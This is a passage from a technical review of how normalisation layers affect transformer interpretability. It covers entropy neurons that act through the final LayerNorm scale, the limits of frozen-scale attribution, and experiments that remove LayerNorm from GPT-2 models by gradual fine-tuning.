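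Knittel and Pfister found that token and position embeddings dominate the first MLP layer and that attention has a limited effect there. The two results are compatible because their figures are averages over the whole layer, and 100 neurons are only about 3% of it.

### Rescaling activations before training a dictionary

Scale also matters when researchers train a transcoder or sparse autoencoder. The encoder is a ReLU layer with biases, so multiplying the activations by a positive constant c has the same effect on which features fire as dividing the biases by c. A bias that filters out weak matches in an early layer, where the residual stream has a small norm, may filter out almost nothing in a late layer.

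Researchers commonly multiply all activations from a layer by one constant before training, often chosen so that the average squared length equals the number of dimensions. This lets them use similar starting values and learning rates for different layers and models. Without this scaling, biases would take much longer to reach a useful size when activations are large, because the usual optimisers change a bias by a similar amount per step however large the activations are.

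Rescaling activations also keeps the sparsity penalty at a similar strength relative to the reconstruction error. If activations become 10 times larger and the feature activations grow to match, the squared error grows 100-fold, but a penalty on the sum of feature activations grows only 10-fold. The same penalty coefficient then produces a less sparse dictionary.

Unlike LayerNorm, scaling by a single constant preserves the differences in length between token vectors, and researchers can fold the constant into the weights after training. But very long vectors can distort the constant. If the first of 128 token vectors is ten times as long as the others, it raises the average squared length by about 77%. Researchers can avoid this by leaving first tokens out of the average.

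Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on MLP inputs taken after LayerNorm, which standardises each token's scale. But shrinking a feature's encoder weights and bias while enlarging its decoder vector to match still lowers their sparsity penalty, without changing the output or making the features any sparser. Ameisen and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector inside the penalty.

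### Normalisation in models built for interpretability

Some researchers change the model itself instead of training a substitute for its layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists weight-sparse training among the methods meant to make models interpretable by design. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025), which are trained so that most weights are exactly zero, use RMSNorm rather than LayerNorm.

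RMSNorm suits such models because it preserves zeros. It turns the stream vector (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0), whereas centring alone turns it into (3, −1, −1, −1), where every entry seems to carry a signal. Folding RMSNorm's gain into a weight matrix also preserves zeros, because it only rescales the columns. Folding in LayerNorm's centring removes most of the sparsity, since it turns a row such as (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

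A circuit diagram that shows only the nonzero weights omits the normalisation scale, through which every active entry of the residual stream can affect a neuron.

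## MLP neurons that act by changing the final normalisation scale

Some MLP neurons affect a model's predictions almost entirely through the normalisation scale, which most attribution methods hold fixed. Researchers call them entropy neurons or confidence neurons, because they change the model's confidence while hardly changing which token it ranks first. The best-studied ones are in the last MLP layer, whose output goes only to the final normalisation and the unembedding.

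### A large neuron with almost no effect on the logits

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes a neuron in a GPT-2 Medium model that acts by changing the final normalisation scale. The researchers found it while examining neurons with unusually large weights, which they expected to be important because weight decay penalises large weights during training. Most of these neurons turned out to be uninteresting, and many fired only at the start of a text. The neuron they found, neuron 945 in the last layer, had the 15th largest weights in the model but barely seemed to affect the output.

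Multiplying neuron 945's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives nearly the same number for every token, and softmax cancels any shift that is equal across tokens. The numbers varied less across tokens for neuron 945 than for any other neuron in the model.

Gurnee and colleagues fixed neuron 945's activation at a series of values and did the same with 20 randomly chosen neurons for comparison. As neuron 945's activation rose, the final normalisation scale increased sharply, and so did the entropy of the output, meaning that the model spread its probability over more tokens, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

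### From length to confidence

The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. The neuron fires and adds a long vector to the residual stream, in a direction that the unembedding ignores.
2. The stream gets longer, which increases the normalisation scale.
3. The final LayerNorm divides the whole stream by this larger number, including the part that the unembedding reads.
4. All the logits shrink by the same factor.
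5. Softmax turns the smaller differences between logits into more even probabilities.

Suppose the part of the stream that the unembedding reads has length 10 and gives three tokens the logits (2, 1, 0).

| | Neuron off | Neuron on |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the part the unembedding reads | 10 | 10 |
| Length of the part it ignores | 0 | 17.3 |
| Length of the whole stream | 10 | 20 |
| Logits | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
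| Probability of the top token | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 1.02 |

The last step works because softmax is sensitive to the scale of the logits. If the neuron instead subtracted 1 from every logit, giving (1, 0, −1), the probabilities would not change.

The example also suggests why such neurons need large weights. The ignored part is perpendicular to the rest, so the lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. To double the stream's length, an added vector must be 1.7 times as long as the stream. A vector half as long lengthens the stream by only 12%, and one a tenth as long by 0.5%.

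A smaller write is enough if the stream already has a large component in the ignored direction, and a neuron that writes in the opposite direction can then shorten the stream. In the example, subtracting 10 from the ignored component reduces the total length from 20 to about 12.4, and the logits grow to about (1.6, 0.8, 0). Gurnee and colleagues found an "anti-entropy" neuron of this kind one layer earlier. Its output weights point almost opposite to those of neuron 945 (a cosine similarity of −0.886), and activating it lowered both the normalisation scale and the entropy.

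They also found that raising neuron 945's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, and concluded that the true mechanism might be more complicated. One possible explanation is that the residual stream in those cases already had a component opposite to the neuron's output, so the output first cancelled part of that component.

The ranking of tokens is exactly preserved only if the final normalisation has no bias. LayerNorm's bias β adds a fixed term to the logits:

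logits = W′x/σ + W_U β

Here W′ is the unembedding matrix W_U with LayerNorm's gain and centring folded in. As σ grows, the logits approach W_U β, where β is LayerNorm's bias, instead of zero, so two tokens with nearly equal logits can change order. With RMSNorm, a change in scale cannot reorder tokens if neither the RMSNorm nor the unembedding has a bias.

### Directions that the unembedding ignores

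Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, applied a singular value decomposition to GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix. This finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. The amplification drops to nearly zero at around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions, which they call the effective null space, hardly affect the logits. This is surprising, because the matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, which leaves plenty of room to keep every direction distinct. Six entropy neurons that they selected in the last layer write almost exclusively into the effective null space.

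A direction is useful to an entropy neuron only if writing along it also changes the LayerNorm scale. The all-ones direction has no effect on the logits, but writing along it would not change the scale, because LayerNorm subtracts that component before computing the standard deviation.

Dropout during training may help create the null space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that were identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. That version had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. They suggest that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions unused. They did not test whether the version with dropout also had more or stronger entropy neurons.

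### Separating the two routes to the output

A last-layer neuron can affect the logits directly, through the unembedding, or indirectly, by changing the final normalisation scale. To separate the two routes, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss on each token. They did this once with the scale recomputed, which gives the total effect, and once with the scale frozen at its original value, which gives what they call the direct effect. Baroni and colleagues use "direct effect" for an effect measured with the scale recomputed.

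The share of the effect that depends on the scale is

1 − (effect with frozen scale) / (total effect).

If replacing a neuron's activation changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 with the scale frozen, the share is 80%.

The test on GPT-2 Small used 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the scale made no significant difference to the effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons. It made a large difference for the six entropy neurons, leaving some with only a small fraction of their effect.

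| Model | Final normalisation | Share of effect through the scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | LayerNorm | 80% |
| Phi-2 | LayerNorm | 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | RMSNorm | 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | RMSNorm | 30–40% |

Both groups include models with LayerNorm and models with RMSNorm, so the choice of normalisation does not explain the difference. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that other differences in architecture and training are responsible. In Pythia and Gemma, most of the effect remains when the scale is frozen, so the term "entropy neuron" describes these neurons less well.

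### Why frozen-scale attribution misses them

Direct logit attribution (DLA) attributes almost no effect on the logits to an entropy neuron, because multiplying the neuron's output by the unembedding gives almost zero. In the example, DLA assigns it (0, 0, 0). But removing the neuron and recomputing the scale changes the logits from (1, 0.5, 0) to (2, 1, 0), so the neuron's actual effect is (−1, −0.5, 0).

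The neuron's influence appears in the attribution only as smaller contributions from the other components. Each contributes half as much to the logits as it would with the neuron off. An analyst who looks at a single token cannot tell from these contributions that a neuron caused the reduction. Circuit tracing has the same limitation, because its attribution graphs also hold the final normalisation denominator fixed.

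Even when the scale is recomputed, checking only whether the top token changes will usually show no effect, whereas entropy, loss and the difference between two logits all respond to a change of scale.

### Hedging against confident mistakes

Lower confidence reduces the loss when the model is wrong and increases it when the model is right. In the example, turning the neuron on raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.68 if the top token is correct and lowers it from 2.41 to 1.68 if the third token is correct.

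Stolfo and colleagues tested neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons, by limiting its activation to its average value and comparing the loss on each token before and after. The neuron's normal activity slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses on confident mistakes. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar effect. These tests used activations that occurred on ordinary text, so they are better evidence that models use the mechanism than the earlier experiments with forced values.

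The clearest case is repeated text, where induction heads often make a model very confident. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. On the second copy, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Holding neuron 2378's activation down to its average from the first copy reduced the entropy by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. Results on repeated phrases in natural text were consistent with this.

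Induction heads raise the model's confidence, but they also activate neuron 2378, which limits that confidence. Forcing one induction head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, which effectively turns the head off, clearly lowered the neuron's activation. Turning off two more induction heads as well brought the activation close to its level on the first copy.

Neurons can also regulate confidence without changing the scale. Stolfo and colleagues identified "token frequency neurons", which move the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training data. Models tend towards these frequencies when uncertain. These neurons act directly on the logits, so DLA can detect them. One in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, because the model otherwise predicts them even more often than they occur.

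### What happens when the scale is fixed

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation scale, they should stop working when the scale is fixed. Baroni and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* with GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned to work with a fixed scale (LN-free models). They ranked last-layer neurons by the ratio of the size of their output weights to the variance of their effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Medium, neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in the original model, in an ordinarily fine-tuned copy and in the LN-free model.

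They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average on 1,000 sequences. In the original model this increased the loss for all three neurons, most for neuron 3144. The effect was much smaller in the ordinarily fine-tuned copy and disappeared in the LN-free model. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the neurons in the LN-free model still had the same distinctive weight pattern and lacked only the route through the scale. The weights alone are therefore not enough to establish whether such a neuron has any effect.

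The reduced effect after ordinary fine-tuning is harder to explain because that copy still has LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues found that the null space of its unembedding was slightly smaller and that the neurons overlapped a little with directions outside it. They suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it.

The LN-free version of GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident. Its average output entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original model. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so a zero has probably slipped in.)

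Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this overconfidence. Replacing the activations of all three neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered its entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. The LN-free model's entropy was about 12% lower than the original's. Other entropy neurons could account for some of the difference, and so could fine-tuning, because the original model did not undergo it.

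When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three neurons in the ordinarily fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to about 2.785, the same as in the LN-free model. But the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%, so they conclude that something else contributes to the overconfidence. They suggest that attention and MLP layers may represent uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies more. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the slides by Baroni, Khara and colleagues for a later conference version, still lists the cause as an open question.

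The pattern is weaker in GPT-2 XL:

| GPT-2 XL version | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Ordinarily fine-tuned | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| LN-free | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Here ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy more than fine-tuning that removed LayerNorm, and calibration got only slightly worse. Baroni and colleagues also report that disabling the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 XL had the opposite effect from the one in smaller models. They describe this as an increase in confidence, which is confusing because the lower entropy in the smaller models also means higher confidence. If the effect was reversed, the three may include anti-entropy neurons. The ranking does not separate these from entropy neurons, because it does not depend on whether a neuron lengthens or shortens the stream.

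### Entropy neurons in newer models

Two studies from 2025 looked for entropy neurons in newer models, including some with RMSNorm. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether these neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It identifies entropy neurons by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and keeping the ten whose effect on the logits varies least. The base and post-trained versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so the study concludes that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence.

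The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an entropy neuron's effect depends on how strongly it fires, which depends on all the earlier layers. Post-training could change its activation a great deal while barely changing its output weights. It would be better to compare the neurons' activations on the same text before and after post-training, or to disable the neurons in both versions of the model.

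Selecting neurons by weight size may also miss some that act through the normalisation scale. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues selected last-layer neurons that write mainly into the null space and have little direct effect on the logits, without considering the size of their weights. In Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, these neurons had smaller output weights than most others. They would therefore lengthen the residual stream less for a given activation, unless the stream already had a large component in the same direction.

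Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether the neurons discourage copying from the prompt. They gave models a false statement followed by its own beginning, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and replaced each neuron's activation with its average. In Phi-1.5, this mainly affected prompts where the model had given neither the true answer nor the one in the prompt. The model switched to copying the prompt on 2.5% of these, compared with 0.3% when they disabled random sets of neurons. Where the model had given the answer it learned in training, it switched on only 0.4% of prompts, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The corresponding figure for Llama-3-8B was 6.2%.

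The normalisation scale cannot explain the switches in Llama-3-8B. The models in this test always output their most likely token, and without a bias in the final normalisation or the unembedding, changing the scale cannot change which token that is. Neurons in the last layer have no later layers to act through, so the switches must come from the small part of their output that the unembedding maps to logits. The experiment is therefore evidence that these neurons influence copying, but not that they do so by changing the scale.

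## GPT-2 models with LayerNorm removed

Freezing the normalisation scale simplifies an analysis, but the model still computes a new scale for every token, so some researchers have changed the model instead. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small with a fixed linear map. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extended the method to GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL.

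### Replacing the scale with a constant

The replacement divides by a constant σ̄, the average of the per-token standard deviation σ over many tokens:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / σ̄ + β

The centring, gain and bias keep their form. The formula now depends on the token only through x and its mean, so an analyst can fold the whole operation into the next weight matrix.

When Heimersheim replaced σ with a constant in every LayerNorm of GPT-2 Small at once, the model broke irreparably. The change had seemed feasible because σ varied little between ordinary tokens in earlier measurements. The loss either stopped being a valid number or stayed far above 20, while guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

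This is partly because the first token's residual stream vector can be about ten times as long as those of other tokens. LayerNorm removes this difference before the attention heads read the vectors. With a fixed divisor, the first token's key becomes ten times as long, which multiplies its score for any query by ten. If the first token used to score 1 and another token 0, the ratio between their attention weights rises from 2.7 to about 22,000.

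Without LayerNorm, errors in scale also stop fading. With LayerNorm, a vector that is 10% too long produces the same layer output as one of the correct length, so each layer's addition to the stream dilutes the excess. With a fixed divisor, the layer's input is 10% too large and its output usually grows as well. The next layer then receives a stream whose scale doesn't match the constant chosen for it. These mismatches can build up across the 25 LayerNorm positions in GPT-2 Small.

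### The removal schedule

Heimersheim therefore removed the LayerNorms step by step while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The loss jumped after removals, sometimes to about 20, but further training usually brought it back down.

Two other precautions helped. Heimersheim split the LayerNorm before each attention layer into one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because the value path was more sensitive to a fixed scale. Heimersheim also gave the first token its own, larger constant, and did the same for end-of-text tokens in the value path. These special cases were removed near the end of fine-tuning.

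Removing the LayerNorms gradually gave a lower loss than removing them all at once. One schedule removed all 24 LayerNorms inside the blocks at the same step, and the model's loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1. This run still kept the final LayerNorm for another 250 steps and used separate constants for the exceptional tokens, which may be why it recovered at all. The best schedule spread the removals over hundreds of steps and reached a loss of 3.000, compared with 3.095 for the original model and 2.966 for a control that received the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. The most gradual schedule avoided large spikes but ended slightly higher, at 3.006.

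Baroni and colleagues removed the LayerNorms in the same order:

1. The LayerNorm before each MLP layer, from the first layer to the last.
2. Those for the queries and keys.
3. Those for the values.
4. The final LayerNorm before the unembedding.

In GPT-2 Small, the first LayerNorm was removed at fine-tuning step 20 and the last at step 104, and fine-tuning then continued until step 300. In GPT-2 XL, the removals lasted until step 722 of 800.

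The original method worked for GPT-2 Small and Medium, but in GPT-2 Large and XL it led to exploding gradients, which grow so large that an update ruins the weights. According to a blog post on *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the researchers suspected a mismatch between the frozen constants and the actual standard deviations. Heimersheim had computed the constants in advance, but the standard deviations drift during fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues instead kept updating the average standard deviation for each LayerNorm and froze it only when they removed that LayerNorm.

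They also added an auxiliary loss that evens out the scale across tokens:

L_aux = λ · average of (σ_t − σ̂)²

Here σ_t is the standard deviation of token t's stream just before the final LayerNorm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target σ̂ is the average of σ_t over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The penalty still applies to those excluded tokens, so it pulls their standard deviations towards σ̂ too.

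The blog post also reports a bug in how the earlier code treated the first token. LayerNorm removal went more smoothly after the fix, but ending the first token's special treatment as the last step almost always caused a spike, and the model did not recover. The final schedule omits this step because the auxiliary loss brings the first token's activation scale closer to that of the other tokens during fine-tuning.

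### The cost by model size

The table gives each model's average loss on OpenWebText and on a filtered version of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The filter excludes sequences containing tokens that do not occur in OpenWebText. The fine-tuned control had the same number of training steps as the LN-free model but kept its LayerNorms.

| GPT-2 size | OpenWebText: original | OpenWebText: fine-tuned | OpenWebText: LN-free | Filtered Pile: original | Filtered Pile: fine-tuned | Filtered Pile: LN-free |
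|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The measured effect of removing LayerNorm depends on the control. On OpenWebText, the LN-free models beat the originals at every size, but only because they had extra training on that kind of text. They did worse than the fine-tuned controls by 0.014 to 0.067. On the filtered Pile, they did worse than the originals by 0.025 to 0.096. Ordinary fine-tuning caused part of this gap, accounting for 0.073 of the 0.081 difference in GPT-2 Large.

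Heimersheim estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 in GPT-2 Small is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. That difference would matter to a company selling a model, but less to a researcher who wants a capable model that is easier to analyse.

The amount of data needed grew more slowly than model size. GPT-2 XL has about twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only 2.7 times as many steps. Computing time still rose from 1.5 to 26 GPU hours, and the larger models required a lot of tuning.

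Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap to the controls, but the gap stayed roughly constant. They concluded that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit. The blog post also lists the loss of the entropy neurons and the removal procedure itself as possible causes of the gap.

### Three sequences that broke GPT-2 XL

On the unfiltered Pile, the LN-free GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. Their median token losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Three of about 10,000 sequences caused almost all of the difference in average loss.

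In all three sequences, the loss spiked after a line break, when the next token was a tab, a form feed or another line break. The fine-tuning data did not contain these tokens or combinations. The loss on single tokens reached 5 million. In one sequence it then stayed in the hundreds or thousands for many ordinary words, perhaps because later positions attended to the position of the spike.

A final LayerNorm prevents losses as large as 5 million, because fixing the vector's length limits how far apart two logits can be. A loss that large requires a gap of about 5 million between logits, which only an unnormalised residual stream can produce. The LN-free model works well on text that resembles its fine-tuning data but has no safeguard if the stream suddenly grows.

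### Removing every LayerNorm gradually

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, found that one can remove all the LayerNorms together if the change is gradual. They mixed each LayerNorm with its replacement:

g · LayerNorm(x) + (1 − g) · FakeLN(x)

A gate g, shared by the whole model, fell smoothly from 1 to 0 during fine-tuning. FakeLN here has its own trainable gain and a constant that makes its initial output as close as possible to LayerNorm's.

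The gradual method produced an LN-free GPT-2 Large with a loss of 2.623 on OpenWebText, almost the same as the 2.624 of Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuned control. Its LN-free GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.531, worse than that of Baroni and colleagues' LN-free model. The gap in loss between LN-free models and controls therefore depends partly on how LayerNorm is removed. The gradual method also avoided the breakdown on the unfiltered Pile, where its LN-free GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65.

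Kanavalau and colleagues also tried keeping only the final LayerNorm. Without it, the model can reduce its training loss on a correct prediction just by enlarging the last residual stream vector. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) give a loss of 0.41 if the first token is correct, and doubling them to (4, 2, 0) lowers it to 0.14. Kanavalau and colleagues call this "logit chasing". In small models they trained from scratch, the logits grew rapidly when they removed the final normalisation without replacing it.

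Their remedy is a penalty that pulls the final scale towards a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues instead used a target that moves with the batch's average scale, so their penalty evens out the scale across tokens but does not stop it from growing for all of them together. Logit chasing might therefore contribute to the overconfidence of their LN-free models, although neither group tested this.

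### Which LayerNorms were hardest to remove

Loss jumped most when Baroni and colleagues removed the LayerNorms before the MLP layers. Removing those for queries, keys and values caused only small jumps. However, they removed the MLP LayerNorms first, before the model had adapted to any fixed scale, so the larger jumps don't show that MLP layers depend most on a steady input scale.

Exploding gradients, by contrast, occurred most often during the removal of the value LayerNorms. In some runs, the researchers could remove the MLP LayerNorms of all layers at once, and likewise those for the queries and keys, but they always had to space out the removal of the value LayerNorms. Order may matter here too, because by that stage each value LayerNorm was the last normalisation left in its block, and removing it left nothing to stop a large input from producing a large output. However, Heimersheim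 had found the value path more sensitive in earlier trials, which suggests that order is not the only reason. Repeating the removal in a different order would help separate the two explanations.

### First tokens and attention sinks

In the LN-free GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual stream stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, much like that of other tokens, instead of jumping to about 3,600. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it. A fixed divisor also creates pressure to keep lengths similar, because it doesn't shrink unusually long vectors to a standard length before they enter later layers.

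The first token is also an attention sink: many heads give it a large share of their attention regardless of its content. Researchers had linked this behaviour to the token's long vector. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% in the original GPT-2 Medium to 45.3% in the LN-free version, a modest drop for such a large change in vector length. Some of the drop may come from fine-tuning, which the original model did not undergo.

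Most attention sinks therefore do not depend on a long first-token vector. This fits how LayerNorm works, because it removes the vector's length before the original model's heads receive it. Length could affect the heads only indirectly, for example by making it harder for later layers to change the vector's direction.

### How far the findings carry over

In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the ICLR 2026 version, they say only that it is "not essential at inference" for comparable performance in these models. They also changed "Transformers" in the title to "Small Transformers".

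The later wording fits the evidence better, because a model that can be trained to work without a component may have relied on it before. Entropy neurons, for example, work in the original GPT-2 Medium but not in the LN-free version. The experiments also started from models trained with LayerNorm, so they provide little evidence about its role during training.

Similarly, the ease with which a model adapts to a fixed scale does not show what the scale did in the original model. This weakens Heimersheim's suggestion, based on that adaptation, that freezing the scale in an analysis probably hides little of importance. Direct logit attribution, for instance, is exact in the LN-free GPT-2 Small but off by about half in the original. The two ways of fixing the scale also differ, because analysts usually freeze each token's recorded scale, which reproduces the original output exactly, whereas the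 LN-free model uses one constant for all tokens.

Heimersheim leaves open whether findings about a model without LayerNorm apply to the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution when using one model as a proxy for the other. Claims about what a neuron responds to may well carry over, since fine-tuning was short and the same entropy neurons kept their distinctive weights. Claims about confidence, vector length or the first token are unlikely to carry over. Researchers can check a circuit by repeating the key interventions in the original model. They can also repeat them in the fine-tuned control to see whether any difference comes from fine-tuning alone.

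### Later uses and other model families

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed LayerNorm to make formal proofs about a circuit easier. The model was the size of GPT-2 Small but used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, and sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Removing all 25 LayerNorms over 5,000 training steps raised the loss by only 0.0087. However, the baseline was the model before these steps, so the extra training may have hidden part of the increase caused by the removal.

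Without a final LayerNorm, the logits are a linear function of the last residual stream vector, which makes it easy to calculate how much disturbance a prediction can withstand. Let u_y and u_t be the unembedding vectors of the preferred token and a competitor. If no entry of the stream changes by more than ε, the preferred token's lead can shrink by at most

ε · (sum of the absolute entries of u_y − u_t)

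For example, if the lead is 3 and the sum is 200, the prediction stays the same for any ε below 0.015. With LayerNorm, the same disturbance would also change the divisor, which would make the calculation harder.

Somani applied this to a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and proved that its choice was correct and stable on 1,280 prompts. In addition to LayerNorm removal, the proof required replacing an attention head with a short symbolic program and adjusting its output weights, so the result describes a modified model rather than a circuit that training produced.

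A theorem in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2026) also assumes there is no normalisation. It shows that one can eliminate an attention layer's query matrix, if it is invertible, by describing the residual stream in new coordinates and adjusting the other matrices to match. LayerNorm interferes with this because it depends on the length of the residual vector, which a change of coordinates generally alters. The theorem therefore applies to a pretrained GPT-2 only after its LayerNorms are removed.

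There is still little evidence from newer model families. The blog post describes an attempt on Pythia models that the team did not have time to finish. In slides from April 2026, Baroni and colleagues ask whether removal works "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". This wording suggests that they later succeeded with Pythia, but the slides give no results for it.

The closest test of a modern design comes from Kanavalau and colleagues, who trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. The models had RMSNorm, rotary position embeddings and the gated MLP layers that Llama uses, and the researchers phased out normalisation during training. Compared with models that kept normalisation, the loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher when they removed all but the final RMSNorm, and 0.8% to 1.8% higher when they removed every RMSNorm. They note that experiments on such small models do not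 show whether the method works with the extreme activations of large ones.

### Training without LayerNorm from the start

Nabeshima (2024) trained TinyModel, a four-layer model of children's stories, without normalisation from the start. Baroni and colleagues expect this approach to work only for small models, so they start from a trained model.

Other researchers replace LayerNorm with a simpler function. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed Dynamic Tanh, which applies tanh(αx), with a learned α, to each entry of the stream. The function is nearly linear for small entries and levels off for large ones, so it limits extreme values without computing a standard deviation. Kanavalau and colleagues report that it performs competitively in several kinds of transformer. One successor is Derf, from a 2026 study of which bounded functions can replace normalisation. *When Does Removing LayerNorm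 Help?* (2026) cites another, a bounded hyperbolic tangent from the same year.

With Dynamic Tanh, one entry of the stream no longer affects how the others are scaled before the next layer, but the contributions to a single entry no longer add up. If two components write 0.5 and 2 to an entry and α is 1, the function gives 0.46 and 0.96 for them separately but only 0.99 for their sum. An analyst can't restore additivity by freezing one number per token, as with LayerNorm, because each entry needs its own factor.

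Starting from a trained model also seems to help when researchers replace softmax along with LayerNorm. *LENS* (2026) replaces both operations with learnable alternatives in Pythia models of 14 and 70 million parameters. The 14-million-parameter version did worse than the standard model on all three test sets when trained from random weights. Models that started from trained weights recovered most of their performance.

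### ReLU and GELU without LayerNorm

Removing LayerNorm changes which activation function works best. Jha and Reagen (2024), in *ReLU's Revival*, trained small language models from scratch on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. The table shows their perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | GELU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with LayerNorm | 2.688 | 2.757 |
| GPT-2 without LayerNorm | 3.197 | 2.936 |
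| Pythia-70M with LayerNorm | 3.512 | 3.590 |
| Pythia-70M without LayerNorm | 4.086 | 3.736 |

GELU is slightly better than ReLU with LayerNorm, but ReLU is clearly better without it, by 8.2% in GPT-2. Both the GELU and ReLU models still do worse without LayerNorm than with it.

Jha and Reagen explain this through attention. In the GELU model without LayerNorm, 58% of heads spread their attention very evenly, with an entropy in the top quarter of the range, compared with 23% in the ReLU model. They call this excess of high-entropy heads "entropic overload" and argue that ReLU neurons specialise more, which helps heads stay distinct. The measurements show that overload and poor performance occur together, but don't establish that one causes the other.

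In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) later measured how the variance of each MLP layer's activations is distributed over directions, before and after the activation function. The activation function barely changed this distribution in the first six layers of the GELU model without LayerNorm, and nearly all the variance stayed in a few directions. In the first two layers of the ReLU model, it raised the effective number of directions by a factor of 20 to 300.

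This may be because GELU and ReLU respond differently to scale. If the residual stream is small in the early layers without LayerNorm, GELU neurons there would be almost linear and leave the distribution of variance as it was. ReLU is positively homogeneous, so ReLU neurons would still switch as sharply as usual. Measuring the pre-activations in those layers would test this.

Homogeneity cannot fully explain ReLU's advantage in models without LayerNorm, because leaky ReLU is also homogeneous. When Jha and Reagen let such a model learn the slope for negative inputs, the slope moved towards zero, the value at which leaky ReLU becomes ordinary ReLU. This model reached a perplexity of 3.081, compared with 2.988 for ReLU and 3.223 for GELU in the same study. When the slope was fixed at 0.05 or more, training became unstable in the deeper layers, and this happened sooner with larger slopes.
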